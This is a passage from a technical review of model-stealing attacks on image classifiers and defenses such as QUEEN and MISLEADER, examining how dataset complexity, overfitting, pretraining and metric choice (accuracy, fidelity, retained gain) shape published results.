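In d dimensions, halving the typical distance between neighbors takes 2ᵈ times as many images, which is about a thousand times as many for d = 10 and a million for d = 20. When the intrinsic dimension is high, a few thousand queries leave most of the target's behavior unexplored, unless the copy's starting model already captures what the queries miss.

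The experiments below use neither measure. They compare whole datasets, which usually changes several properties at once.

### One budget, very different attacks

A fixed query budget confounds dataset complexity with the number of images per class. The table shows how many images per class 1,000 queries provide on five datasets if the attacker spreads them evenly.

| Dataset | Queries per class | Queries as a share of the target's training set | Queries needed for 100 per class |
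|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 2% | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 2% | 10,000 |
| Indoor-67 | 15 | 7% | 6,700 |
| CUB-200 | 5 | 17% | 20,000 |
| Caltech-256 | 4 | 4% | 25,600 |

The attack on the bird classifier uses a twentieth as many queries per class as the attack on CIFAR-10, but eight times as many relative to the size of the target's training set, which is the measure *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk et al.) uses. The two comparisons differ because the bird attacker has very few examples of each species, but the owner had only about 30 per species to train on.

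Assuming an even spread is also optimistic. If the attacker draws 1,000 bird photographs at random, about 25 of the 200 species will get two or fewer, and one or two species will probably get none. If the copy still recognizes most species, much of that ability must come from elsewhere, most likely from the pretrained model it started with.

The CIFAR-10 learning curves in the previous section show how the number of images affects accuracy when nothing else changes. Going from 4,500 original images per class to 100 lowered the accuracy of the pretrained ResNet-18 copy by 13 points and that of SimpleNet, which started from random weights, by 40. The curves stop at 100 images per class, which takes 1,000 queries. With the same number of queries, an attacker copying a bird classifier gets only five images per class.

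### Why copying usually gets harder

In *ML-Doctor*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021) ran the same attack on 20 targets, one for each combination of five network designs and four datasets. They resized every image to 32 × 32 pixels and split each dataset into four equal parts. They trained the target on one part and gave another to the attacker, who knew the target's architecture and received its full probabilities. For a ResNet-18, fidelity was 92.7% on Fashion-MNIST (small gray pictures of clothing) and 52.4% on STL-10 (color photographs of animals and vehicles).

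Fashion-MNIST and STL-10 both have ten classes, and Liu, Wen and colleagues gave them the same resolution, so neither property can explain the gap. But they ranked the datasets' complexity by judgment, and their ranking is debatable. They place one face dataset, CelebA, above another, UTKFace, partly because CelebA has ten times as many images, but more images should normally make copying easier. Fashion-MNIST also has more images than STL-10, with 1,750 per class in each quarter of the dataset, compared with 325.

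One proposed reason is that attackers find it harder to obtain data as complex as the target's. That may be true in practice, but it can't explain this result, because the attacker received an equal share of the same dataset.

Their other explanation, overfitting, fits the results better. An overfitted network has memorized its training images and does much worse on new ones. All 20 targets classified their own training images perfectly, but the ResNet-18 targets scored 90.9% on new images of clothing and only 52.4% on new images from STL-10. When an overfitted target classifies unfamiliar images, many of its answers follow no pattern that a copy could learn from other images. Liu, Wen and colleagues also varied how long they trained the targets on the two face datasets. As training increased from 10 to 100 passes through the data, the targets became harder to copy, although the images stayed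 the same.

Enough queries and a good starting model can make up for most of the difficulty that a complex dataset adds. In *QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), an attacker sent 50,000 unrelated photographs to each of four undefended targets and received full probabilities. The copy reached 94% of the target's accuracy on CIFAR-10, 88% on CIFAR-100, 98% on CUB-200 and 96% on Caltech-256. By this measure, the two datasets with the most classes were the easiest to copy. The targets and copies for those two datasets were ResNet-50s. They were probably pretrained on ImageNet, because about 6,000 bird photographs would hardly be enough to train a ResNet-50 from scratch to 82% accuracy. The attacker also sent more than eight times as many images as were used to train the bird classifier.

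### The complexity of the attacker's own images

The complexity of the attacker's images affects how well the attacker can judge the copy. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues let the attacker hold back 5,000 images for checking, then compared the copy's accuracy on those images with its accuracy on real CIFAR-10 test images, which the attacker would not have. The table gives the results for a pretrained ResNet-18 that copied a ResNet-34 trained from scratch.

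| Attacker's images | Queries | Accuracy in the attacker's check | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 | 1,000 | 64.3% | 71.3% |
| CINIC-10 | 5,000 | 68.4% | 82.2% |
| CINIC-10 | 45,000 | 71.0% | 89.4% |
| Synthetic | 1,000 | 94.6% | 66.1% |
| Synthetic | 5,000 | 95.7% | 69.4% |
| Synthetic | 45,000 | 95.1% | 77.1% |

With CINIC-10, the attacker underestimates the copy's accuracy by 7 points in the smallest attack and 18 in the largest. With synthetic images, the attacker overestimates it by 29 points at 1,000 queries. When the target was a pretrained ResNet-34, going from 5,000 to 20,000 synthetic queries raised the attacker's estimate from 96.9% to 97.6%, even though the copy's real accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.0%.

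Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that CINIC-10 is more complex than CIFAR-10 and the synthetic set simpler, and that more complex images make better copies. The first conclusion is circular because it rests on the same performance gap it is meant to explain. Part of that gap arises because the target was trained on CIFAR-10 and probably mislabels many CINIC-10 images, and a faithful copy repeats those mistakes. Measured by fidelity, which doesn't penalize the copy for the target's mistakes, the gap at 45,000 queries shrinks from 18 points to 12, so CINIC-10 still seems harder.

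The second conclusion is weaker because realism could explain the better copies as well as complexity could. CINIC-10 contains real photographs, some from CIFAR-10 itself, while a generator made the synthetic images. Low variation within each synthetic class could also explain the result, because extra images would then mostly repeat earlier ones.

Attackers may also need to choose a copying network that suits their images. On CINIC-10, the larger ResNet-34 usually made better copies than ResNet-18, but the smaller network did better with 1,000 or 5,000 synthetic images. If researchers test a defense with the same network on every dataset, part of the difference they find between datasets may come from that choice.

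### Why detection can also get harder

A detector that looks for unfamiliar images works only if the target's training data covers a limited range of subjects. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *MISLEADER* that training data is less and less often this limited, because owners train on large, varied public collections, and that attackers can have equally broad data. They don't measure how much the two overlap. The filter by Atli and colleagues did much worse on Caltech-256 than on CUB-200, which has nearly as many classes, though its classes look much more alike. This is some evidence that the breadth of the training data affects such a filter more than the number of classes or their similarity does.

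Overfitting in the target can also make attacks harder to detect. An overfitted target's training images form tight clusters in its feature space, while honest customers' new photographs fall farther from those clusters. The owner then has to loosen the detector's threshold to avoid flagging those customers, which lets more attack queries through. One would expect this problem with the STL-10 targets of Liu, Wen and colleagues, which scored perfectly on their training images but only about 50% to 60% on new ones, although the experiment included no detector.

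Detectors that keep statistics for each class, as ADD does, can have too few examples to estimate them well. A ResNet-18 describes an image by 512 features, so ADD's covariance matrix for each class has 131,328 different entries. The owner can estimate these from 5,000 images per class on CIFAR-10, but from only about 30 on CUB-200. With 30 images, the estimated matrix shows no variation in at least 483 of the 512 directions in feature space.

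An account's recent queries offer even fewer examples of each class. In a window of 32 images spread at random over 200 species, only about two species would appear more than once, and covariance can't be computed from a single image. With ten classes, the same window holds about three images of each. ADD needed a window of 256 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. A classifier for 200 bird species would need a window of about 500 queries to get as many images per class, and a small attack might be half over by then.

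But this weakness comes from the detector's design. HODA, which pools an account's images regardless of class, caught every simulated attacker on CUB-200 and Caltech-256 after 100 queries. Fast detection is therefore possible even with many classes and few images per class, at least when the queries are unrelated photographs.

### QUEEN on four datasets

QUEEN, Chen and colleagues' defense, also works class by class. It maps the target's features to points in a plane, where each class forms a cluster. It then draws a circle around each cluster's center, with a radius D equal to the average distance of the training images from that center. QUEEN treats queries inside the circle as sensitive because Chen and colleagues found that images of handwritten digits near the center are more useful for training than those at the edge.

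Each new sensitive query occupies a small disc of radius r, unless it overlaps an earlier one. When the discs of a class fill more than a share t of its circle, with queries near the center weighing more, QUEEN starts to falsify the probabilities. It estimates what a copy would answer by averaging several substitute networks. If p is the target's real answer and p̂ that average, QUEEN returns the valid set of probabilities closest in direction to

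2p̂ − p

Training on this answer should push the copy away from the target's real answer. For queries outside the circle, QUEEN blurs the probabilities but keeps the top class.

Chen and colleagues estimate the number of sensitive queries that receive honest answers before the falsification starts as

honest answers per class ≈ t · D² / r²

The allowance applies to each class, so the total grows with the number of classes. In the main experiments, t was 0.2 and r was 0.005. If D were 0.1, for example, the allowance would be 80 honest answers per class, or 800 on CIFAR-10 and 16,000 on CUB-200. An attacker who sent 1,000 bird photographs, five per species, would never reach the threshold. Any defense that counts evidence separately for each class has this problem when the attack uses few queries and the dataset has many classes.

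The published tests use larger attacks. One attacker sent 50,000 natural photographs, taken from a reduced version of ImageNet for the two CIFAR targets and from ImageNet itself for the others. Another started with 1,000 such photographs and altered them to make more queries. The table's hard-label column shows results for copies trained only on the undefended target's top class. The last column gives the best result of any attack on QUEEN, including attacks that try to reconstruct the original probabilities.

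| Target | Attacker's images | No defense | No defense, hard labels | QUEEN, answers used as returned | QUEEN, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 87.4% | 83.8% | 10.0% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 66.7% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 58.4% |
| CUB-200 | 50,000 | 80.8% | 73.1% | 0.5% | 70.2% |
| Caltech-256 | 50,000 | 83.6% | 73.0% | 0.4% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000, then altered | 74.4% | 63.5% | 10.0% | 65.3% |
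| CIFAR-100 | 1,000, then altered | 41.4% | 22.3% | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| CUB-200 | 1,000, then altered | 64.2% | 30.7% | 0.5% | 23.3% |
| Caltech-256 | 1,000, then altered | 64.7% | 28.9% | 0.4% | 37.5% |

(For the undefended CIFAR-10 copy made from 1,000 images, Chen and colleagues list both 63.5% and 74.4%. The table uses the higher figure, because the lower one repeats the hard-label result.)

Dataset complexity doesn't seem to weaken defenses by itself, since QUEEN lowered the copy's accuracy more on the three more complex datasets than on CIFAR-10. Against the best attack with 50,000 photographs, accuracy fell by 3 points on CIFAR-10, 8 on CIFAR-100 and 11 on both CUB-200 and Caltech-256. With 1,000 starting images, it fell by 9, 21, 41 and 27 points, in the same order. When the attacker trained on QUEEN's answers without modifying them, the copy did no better than guessing on any of the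 four datasets.

The hard-label column suggests why they don't. In the larger attack, the best copy under QUEEN always scored within 4 points of one trained on clean hard labels. QUEEN mostly keeps a capable attacker from using the probabilities, which help a copy more on the other three datasets than on CIFAR-10. Switching from soft to hard labels lowered the score of a copy of the undefended bird classifier by 8 points with 50,000 photographs and by 34 points with 1,000 starting images.

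The provider could therefore get much of the same protection by returning only the top class. The best attack on such a target, using 50,000 photographs, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the best attack on QUEEN. Returning only the top class also leaves the target's accuracy unchanged, whereas QUEEN lowered it by 2 to 4 points. However, customers who need probabilities would no longer get them. ModelGuard, another defense, distorts the probabilities without changing the top class. It lowered the best copy's score by 2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 4 to 8 on the other datasets so, like QUEEN, it helped least on the easiest task.

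### MISLEADER on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

MISLEADER has no detector. Cheng and colleagues replace the target with three networks of different designs and return the average of their probabilities. Each network d learns by solving

min over d, max over s: E[L(f(x), d(x))] − λ · E[L(s(x̃), d(x̃))]

Here f is the original target, s is a simulated copy, x is a training image, x̃ is a cropped, distorted or recolored version of one, and L is a measure of disagreement. The first term keeps d close to the target on ordinary images, the second favors making d hard to imitate on the altered ones, and the weight λ sets the balance between them. On ordinary test images, the combined networks scored slightly higher than the original target: 95.5% against 94.9% on CIFAR-10, and 78.2% against 76.7% on CIFAR-100.

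The attackers generated all their queries. One attack used soft labels and made 20 million queries on CIFAR-10 and 200 million on CIFAR-100. Another used hard labels and made 8 million queries on CIFAR-10 and 10 million on CIFAR-100.

| Labels | Copy's network | CIFAR-10, no defense | CIFAR-10, MISLEADER | CIFAR-100, no defense | CIFAR-100, MISLEADER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | ResNet-18 | 87.4% | 40.7% | 58.7% | 15.3% |
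| Soft | MobileNetV2 | 75.2% | 39.8% | 28.4% | 7.7% |
| Soft | DenseNet-121 | 73.9% | 31.7% | 27.3% | 4.9% |
| Hard | ResNet-18 | 84.7% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 55.8% |
| Hard | MobileNetV2 | 79.3% | 67.5% | 62.7% | 46.0% |
| Hard | DenseNet-121 | 68.9% | 60.4% | 63.6% | 45.8% |

With soft labels, MISLEADER removed a larger share of the copies' accuracy on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. The copies lost 73% to 82% of their undefended accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 47% to 57% on CIFAR-10, and subtracting the accuracy of guessing from every score doesn't reverse the order. The drop in percentage points was smaller on CIFAR-100 (21 to 43, compared with 35 to 47 on CIFAR-10), but the copies had less accuracy to lose there, with one scoring only 28% without any defense.

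With hard labels, the copies' accuracy loss grew even in percentage points, from between 8 and 14 on CIFAR-10 to about 17 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 copies still kept about three quarters of their accuracy. MISLEADER is clearly weaker against the hard-label attack, but the attack and the query budget changed along with the label type, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference comes from the labels.

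The soft-label budgets were 20 million queries for the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 and 200 million for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, an average of 2 million per class on both datasets. The undefended copies were still 29 to 47 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, so a shortage of queries per class can't be the only reason that this dataset is harder to copy. The number of training images per class for the target remains a confounder, because it differs by a factor of ten between the datasets.

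### Is complexity the cause?

Only two of these comparisons change a single property. Oliynyk and colleagues varied the query budget on CIFAR-10, which changed the number of images per class. Liu, Wen and colleagues varied how long the target was trained, which changed how much it overfit. Both changes clearly affected the copy, but neither comparison involved a defense.

The two CIFAR datasets come closest to a controlled test of class count. They have the same resolution and the same total number of training images, and Chen and colleagues attacked models trained on them with the same network, photographs and query budget. But going from 10 classes to 100 also cuts the images per class from 5,000 to 500, makes the classes more alike and lowers the target's accuracy from 92.7% to 76.1%. Any of these changes could explain the difference.

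CUB-200 and Caltech-256 have similar numbers of classes, but the classes in CUB-200 are much more alike. Chen and colleagues again used one network and one source of photographs for both datasets. With 50,000 photographs, QUEEN lowered the best copy's score by 11 points on each. If similarity between classes strongly affected this defense, the two drops should have differed, unless Caltech-256's larger number of training images per class, or its greater overlap with ImageNet, happened to cancel the effect.

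The evidence therefore points to specific properties that accompany complexity, rather than to complexity itself. Few images per class and an overfitted target make copying harder, but both can also weaken a defense. Few images per class can leave a class-by-class detector with too little training data, and the owner of an overfitted target may have to loosen the detection threshold to avoid flagging honest customers. A filter for unfamiliar images is less reliable when the target's training data is broad and overlaps with the attacker's images, and a high class count leaves class-by-class detectors with few queries to compare in each class. How much any of this helps an attacker with few queries depends on the detector, and none of these experiments measured whether weaker detection makes up for harder copying.

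Research on model stealing has done little to separate these factors. In their review, Oliynyk and colleagues found that the most common target datasets after CIFAR-10 were datasets of handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and traffic signs, all with small images and at most 43 classes.

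## When the accuracy of the target or the copy misleads

An overfitted or otherwise weak target is harder to copy, so a copy's low accuracy may have little to do with any defense. High accuracy can mislead too, because a copy built on a strong pretrained model can classify images well without behaving much like the target.

### Why a target's mistakes are hard to copy

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues separated the images that a target classified correctly from those it got wrong, and measured how often the copy agreed with it on each. They used joint accuracy, the share of test images that both models label correctly. Let T be the target's accuracy, F the copy's fidelity and J the joint accuracy. When the two models agree, they give either the true label or the same wrong one. Agreement on true labels accounts for J, which leaves F − J for shared mistakes. Dividing by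 the share of images that the target gets right or wrong gives

agreement where the target is right = J / T

agreement where the target is wrong = (F − J) / (1 − T)

One target, a ResNet-34 trained from scratch, was 93.61% accurate. Its copy had a joint accuracy of 92.15% and a fidelity of 93.50%, so it matched 98.44% of the target's correct answers but only 21.13% of its mistakes. The table shows this split for three targets, each copied using the same architecture as the target and 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. Both ResNet-34 copies started from pretrained weights, while the SimpleNet copy started from random weights.

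| Target | Target's accuracy | Fidelity | Agreement where the target is right | Agreement where the target is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, from scratch | 91.76% | 90.61% | 94.83% | 43.57% |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | 93.61% | 93.50% | 98.44% | 21.13% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 97.14% | 96.84% | 98.18% | 51.40% |

A copy can learn correct answers from other images of the same class, but many of the target's mistakes depend on chance details of its training. Oliynyk and colleagues suspect that the copy shares more of these mistakes when both models start from the same kind of weights, either random or pretrained. In the middle row, the two models started from different kinds, and agreement on mistakes was lowest.

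Writing c and w for agreement on correct and wrong answers, fidelity is

F = T · c + (1 − T) · w

If c is larger than w, a more accurate target gives higher fidelity. At the rates in the middle row, each extra point of target accuracy adds about 0.77 points of fidelity.

A copy's fidelity can exceed the target's accuracy, although Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the target's accuracy limits fidelity. This happens whenever the mistakes the two models share outnumber the target's correct answers that the copy fails to reproduce. A pretrained ResNet-34 copy of SimpleNet reached 91.95% fidelity, slightly above the target's accuracy of 91.76%. Jagielski and colleagues reached about 93% fidelity with copies of a clothing classifier that was about 90% accurate, when the attacker had the target's training data and settings.

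The limit matters for judging defenses even if it is only a tendency. In the STL-10 experiment by Liu, Wen and colleagues, the ResNet-18 target's accuracy and the copy's fidelity were both 52.4% without any defense. Someone who tested a defense on that target and reported only that fidelity was below 50% would be crediting the defense for low fidelity that was due to the target's low accuracy.

### Copies that beat their targets

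The copy in the middle row scored 96.67%, three points more than its target. The published percentages are enough to work out how the two models compared on all 10,000 test images. The target got 639 wrong. The copy got 452 of those right, repeated the target's mistake on 135 and chose a different wrong label for the other 52. It also got 146 images wrong that the target had right, so its net gain was 306.

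The next table gives accuracy and then fidelity for nine copies, all trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| Copy | Target: SimpleNet (91.76%) | Target: ResNet-34 from scratch (93.61%) | Target: pretrained ResNet-34 (97.14%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, from scratch | 90.27% / 90.61% | 90.45% / 91.41% | 90.12% / 90.33% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 95.28% / 91.71% | 95.29% / 93.40% | 95.39% / 95.44% |
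| ResNet-34, pretrained | 96.29% / 91.95% | 96.67% / 93.50% | 96.49% / 96.84% |

Within each row, the copy's accuracy varies by less than 0.4 points, although the targets' accuracies differ by more than five points. The copy's accuracy therefore depended on its own network and hardly at all on the target. The SimpleNet copies beat none of the targets, but the pretrained copies beat both targets that had started from random weights, most likely because of the pretraining. The two ResNet-34 targets have the same design, and the pretrained one scored 3.5 points higher, which is about as much as the pretrained copy's lead over the one that started from random weights.

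The choice of images also mattered, because the target's answers to the original images were probably almost all true labels. When a pretrained ResNet-18 copied the same three targets with CINIC-10 images, it beat none of them. Its accuracy was 87.59%, 89.43% and 91.44%, and rose with the target's accuracy.

Raj and Varma used 5,000 unrelated photographs to copy a ResNet-18 target, so true labels can't explain the copy's accuracy. The copy, a ViT-L/16, scored 82.97% on CIFAR-10 and the target scored 80.74%, but the two agreed on only 73.20% of test images. Both models can be right only where they agree, so the copy was right and the target wrong on at least 9.77% of the test images, which is at least half of the target's mistakes.

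For comparison, Raj and Varma copied the same target with a network that started from the same pretrained ResNet-18, and the copy reached 67.02% accuracy and 69.42% fidelity. The stronger starting model raised accuracy by 16 points but fidelity by less than four, so most of the accuracy gain did not come from reproducing the target more closely.

Accuracy close to the target's doesn't prove copying either, because two good classifiers often agree even if neither was copied from the other. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on a share T · A of the images, where A is the copy's accuracy. For the ViT-L/16 copy, this share is 67%, only six points below the observed fidelity. Separately developed classifiers also tend to fail on the same difficult images, which could account for part of those six points.

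Fidelity can be stronger evidence on a harder task. Raj and Varma's ResNet-50 target for indoor scenes scored 45.97%, and its ViT-L/16 copy scored 34.10%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on about 16% of images, yet the two models agreed on 44.70%. Because the copy was right on only 34.10%, both models must have given the same wrong answer on at least 10.6% of the test images. Some of these shared mistakes may be natural confusions between similar rooms, but agreement this far above 16% is hard to explain without copying.

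Fidelity should also be compared with that of a network trained without the target. Jagielski and colleagues attacked a classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures, and used a lenient measure of fidelity based on the five highest-ranked classes. A network trained on ImageNet's own labels, without querying the target, reached 95.11%. The same network reached 96.24% when trained on the target's answers for those images.

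Even real copies with high fidelity can differ on individual images. Two copies that each agree with the target on 96% of images may disagree with each other on up to 8%. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* examined copies of a chest X-ray classifier by randomly switching off 1% to 10% of a copy's internal units, creating 5,000 variants at each of ten rates. Fidelity stayed near 96%, and no variant disagreed with the unaltered copy on more than 4.35% of test images. But depending on the rate and the attack, 30% to 74% of the images received a different label from at least one variant. These percentages depend partly on the number of variants, since one different label in 5,000 is enough to count an image. The results show that many of the copy's labels are fragile, but not that separate attacks would produce models that differ this much.

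### When the undefended copy is weak

A defense's effect is usually measured as the difference in accuracy between a copy made without the defense and one made with it, so a badly trained undefended copy distorts the result. Orekondy and colleagues' copy of a bird classifier reached 68.0% accuracy after 60,000 queries. In *Stealing Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues used 100,000 queries to copy a similar target, and their copy reached about 51%. Both groups sent ImageNet photographs and received full probabilities, and their targets' accuracies were within a point of each other. The 17-point gap between these two undefended copies is larger than the 11 points by which QUEEN lowered the accuracy of the best attack on its bird classifier when the attacker used 50,000 photographs.

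If a copy is already inaccurate without a defense, a defense can't lower its accuracy much. Oliynyk and colleagues list two earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers that used unrelated images, hard labels and about 8,000 queries. One copy reached 31.21% accuracy and the other 71.65%. A perfect defense would reduce either copy to random guessing, which is 10% accurate, so it would lower accuracy by 21 points in the first case and 62 in the second.

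A weak attack can also make a poor defense look strong. Jagielski and colleagues trained some copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier only on images the target had labeled, and others on those images plus the rest of the training images without labels.

| Queries answered | Copy trained on answered images only | Copy trained on unlabeled images too |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 53.35% | 87.98% |
| 1,000 | 73.47% | 90.63% |
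| 4,000 | 86.51% | 93.29% |

These results show that if a detector blocked 3,750 of 4,000 queries (about 94%) and missed the other 250 at random, the score of a copy trained only on the answered images would fall by 33 points, and the defense would appear to work. A copy that also used unlabeled images would fall by only five points and still score 88%. This attacker is unusual in holding all of the target's training images, but the same detector could still pass or fail its test depending on how the researchers train the copy.

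### When the defense lowers the target's accuracy

In their review, Oliynyk and colleagues note that a copy's accuracy means little unless the paper also gives the target's. Both figures are also needed to judge a defense, because it can weaken the copy simply by making the target worse. Suppose the bird company adds noise to every answer, and the target's accuracy falls from 76% to 70% while the copy's falls from 60% to 55%. The copy still has 79% of the target's accuracy, as before, so the defense has made the company's product worse without making the copy worse relative to it.

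Fidelity has this problem too. If a defense lowers the target's accuracy by five points and the copy reproduces the target's correct and wrong answers at the rates given earlier for the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, fidelity falls by almost four points even though copying is no harder. Fidelity also depends on which target the researcher compares the copy with. If the copy has learned the errors that the defense introduced, it can agree less with the original target but more with the defended one.

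A defense can lower the target's accuracy about as much as it lowers the best copy's, as QUEEN did on CIFAR-10. When a target returns only hard labels, any label the defense changes may also be wrong for an honest customer. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore tested two defenses at settings that changed only about 1% of the target's labels. In most cases, the copy's performance fell by no more than 1%. These settings limit the harm to customers, but they also leave the attacker with almost all the original labels.

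### Classes that the copy never learned

An average over all classes can hide complete failure on some of them. Atli and colleagues' copy of the traffic-sign classifier averaged about 61% accuracy, compared with 98% for the target. The copy scored 0% on two of the 43 kinds of sign, on which the target scored 99% and 94%. On two other kinds, the copy scored 88% and 94%.

Atli and colleagues list unbalanced training data and low accuracy on rarely seen classes among the attack's limitations. The attacker sends ImageNet photographs and cannot control which sign classes the target assigns to them. If the target almost never assigns a certain class, the copy gets almost no examples of it, however many queries the attacker sends.

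A small change in the average can therefore have very different causes. In the bird example, the copy fell from 60% to 57% under the detector. It may have become slightly worse at every species. But if ten of the 200 species had average accuracy and the copy lost them completely, the average would also fall by

(10 / 200) · 60% = 3 points

The defense has protected most of the model's value if those ten are the species that customers pay for, but little if the copy still recognizes those ten and has lost others instead. Neither average accuracy nor average fidelity distinguishes the two cases.

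### Test images that the copy has already seen

Test images can also appear among the attacker's queries or in the data used to pretrain the copy. If they are among the queries, the copy can memorize the target's answers to them, including the wrong ones, which inflates fidelity. If the pretraining data pairs them with true labels or captions, accuracy rises instead. With a share s of overlapping test images, an accuracy h on those and a on the others,

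measured accuracy = (1 − s) · a + s · h

Suppose a tenth of the bird photographs in the test set also appear, with species names, in the data used to pretrain the attacker's model, and the copy gets 95% of those right. If its accuracy on fresh photographs is 50%, its measured accuracy is 54.5%. If a defense then reduces the copy to guessing on fresh photographs but doesn't affect its accuracy on the memorized ones, its measured accuracy is still about 10%, twenty times the accuracy of guessing among 200 species. The defense would seem to have let the copy learn something from the target, even though none of the remaining accuracy comes from the target.

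Oliynyk and colleagues advise researchers to check the attacker's images for overlap with the target's training and test data. They add that removing shared images from the attacker's set brings the experiment closer to its stated assumptions, and that the standard test set should stay unchanged so that results remain comparable. This works for query images, but overlap with pretraining data is harder to remove because the attacker downloads a finished model and may not know which images it was trained on. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues describe an earlier study whose copies started from weights pretrained partly on the target's own training data, which gave the attacker a further advantage.

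### When accuracy and fidelity rank defenses differently

Suppose the bird company compares two defenses on 1,000 test photographs, of which the target classifies 760 correctly (both counts are invented). One defense blocks most of the attacker's queries, so the copy relies heavily on its pretrained model. The other answers every query but distorts the probabilities, so the attacker gets an approximation of the target's behavior.

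| Test photographs | No defense | Blocking | Distorted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 540 | 450 | 490 |
| Only the target right | 220 | 310 | 270 |
| Only the copy right | 60 | 120 | 30 |
| Both wrong, same label | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Both wrong, different labels | 80 | 90 | 110 |
| **Accuracy of the copy** | **60%** | **57%** | **52%** |
| **Fidelity** | **64%** | **48%** | **59%** |

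Distorting the answers lowers the copy's accuracy more than blocking does, by eight points compared with three. But blocking is the better defense when measured by fidelity, which it lowers by 16 points, compared with five for distortion. Under blocking, the pretrained model corrects many of the target's mistakes, which keeps the copy accurate but makes it less like the target.

Raj and Varma's results for indoor scenes show a similar reversal, but between targets rather than defenses. The ViT-L/16 copy of a ResNet-34 had higher accuracy than the copy of a ResNet-50 (39.70% compared with 34.10%) but lower fidelity (39.63% compared with 44.70%).

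For the bird company, the better defense depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants a working classifier can get 55.4% accuracy from CLIP ViT-B/16 without querying the target, so they would discard a copy that scores 52%. They end up with 57% under blocking and 55.4% under distorted answers, so the two defenses are nearly equal against theft. Blocking works better against an attacker looking for images that fool the target, because it leaves only 30 shared mistakes, while distorting the answers leaves all 100.

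## Experiments that separate the explanations

The bird company's detector flagged 99% of the attack queries, but the copy's accuracy fell only from 60% to 57%. Those two figures fit all six explanations listed at the start. To tell the explanations apart, the company has to change one part of the attack or defense at a time and measure whether the copy changes too.

| Explanation | Prediction | Experiment | Result that would refute it |
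|---|---|---|---|
| Detection is late or incomplete | The copy gets much worse if the detector flags every attack query from the start | Swap in a perfect detector and keep the response | The copy stays about as good |
| The response is weak | The copy stays well above the no-target baseline even if the detector flags everything | The same swap | The copy falls to the baseline or below |
| The copy hardly needs the target | The attacker does almost as well without the target's answers | Train a no-target baseline | The baseline is far below the defended copy |
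| Complexity weakens the defense | The defense removes less of what the copy gained from the target as the task gets more complex | Vary one property of the dataset, with targets of equal accuracy | The defense removes the same share at every level |
| Accuracy misleads | Fidelity falls much more than accuracy, or the result changes with a more accurate target | Measure both scores and repeat the attack on targets of different accuracy | Both scores fall alike on every target |
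| Chance or an error | The result disappears with new query samples, new seeds or clean test images | Repeat the whole attack and check the code | The result recurs and the checks find nothing |

Several explanations can be true at once. For example, a pretrained model might provide most of the copy's accuracy, while a slow detector lets through the queries that provide the rest. The other experiments are therefore still needed when the evidence supports one explanation.

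### The undefended copy and the baseline

Researchers who test a defense should train the undefended copy themselves, with the same images, starting model and training settings as the defended one, rather than rely on published figures. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues sent 50,000 ImageNet photographs to a CUB-200 classifier that scored 73.7%, and their undefended copy scored 59.3%. That is about midway between the scores of the two undefended bird copies compared earlier, so a difference in training between research groups could easily be mistaken for the effect of a defense.

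The no-target baseline needs to be tuned as carefully as the copy. If the researchers try ten learning rates for the copy and one for the baseline, the baseline's score will probably be too low, and the target will seem to have contributed more than it did.

A no-target baseline uses none of the target's answers, so a copy trained on fewer of them does not qualify. For example, the copies in *D-ADD* that were trained only on real images still used the target's answers to those images.

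### Retained gain

The drop from the undefended copy to the defended one means little until one knows how much the target contributed in the first place. Retained gain expresses what is left of that contribution:

retained gain = (defended − baseline) / (undefended − baseline)

It is 1 if the defense has no effect and 0 if the copy is no better than the attacker could have managed alone.

A four-point drop in the copy's score can be a good or a poor result for a defense, depending on the attacker's baseline. In two hypothetical attacks, the copy scores 78% without the defense and 74% with it. In the first, a strong pretrained model gives the attacker a baseline of 73%, so the target adds five points without the defense and one point with it. The retained gain is 1/5, which means the defense removed 80% of the gain. In the second, the baseline is 30%, so the target adds 48 points without the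 defense and 44 with it, and the defense removed only about 8% of the gain.

Some common measures don't distinguish these two cases. Zhao and colleagues describe the defense success rate as the share of attacks that a defense keeps below a chosen accuracy or fidelity. With a limit of 75%, the defense would succeed against both attacks, and with a limit of 70%, fail against both. They also report that researchers usually score detectors by precision (the share of alarms that are correct), recall (the detection rate) and a combination of the two, none of which involves the copy.

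Retained gain can be negative. In the D-ADD test that mixed 500 real images with unrelated ones, it is −11% for the CIFAR-100 copy if the copy trained on the real images alone is used as the baseline. A sensible attacker would keep the baseline copy in that case, so any negative value amounts to zero in practice.

The formula also works with fidelity in place of accuracy. In the invented comparison of blocking and distorted answers, fidelity was 64% without a defense, 48% under blocking and 59% under distortion. If the attacker's public model agreed with the target on 46% of the photographs before any query, the attacker would keep 11% of the gain in fidelity under blocking and 72% under distortion.

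The retained gain is hard to measure precisely when the target adds little to the baseline. Suppose each of the three accuracies has an independent standard error of one percentage point. In the attack with the 73% baseline, the retained gain of 20% then has a standard error of about 26 percentage points, which is too large to rule out much. With the 30% baseline, the standard error is about 3 points. Researchers should therefore report the three accuracies alongside the ratio and choose tasks on which the target adds much to the baseline.

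### A perfect detector

In an experiment, researchers know which queries belong to the attacker, so they can replace the detector with a list of those queries. This flags every attack query from the start and never flags an honest customer. If they keep the provider's response to flagged queries unchanged, anything the copy still learns must come through that response.

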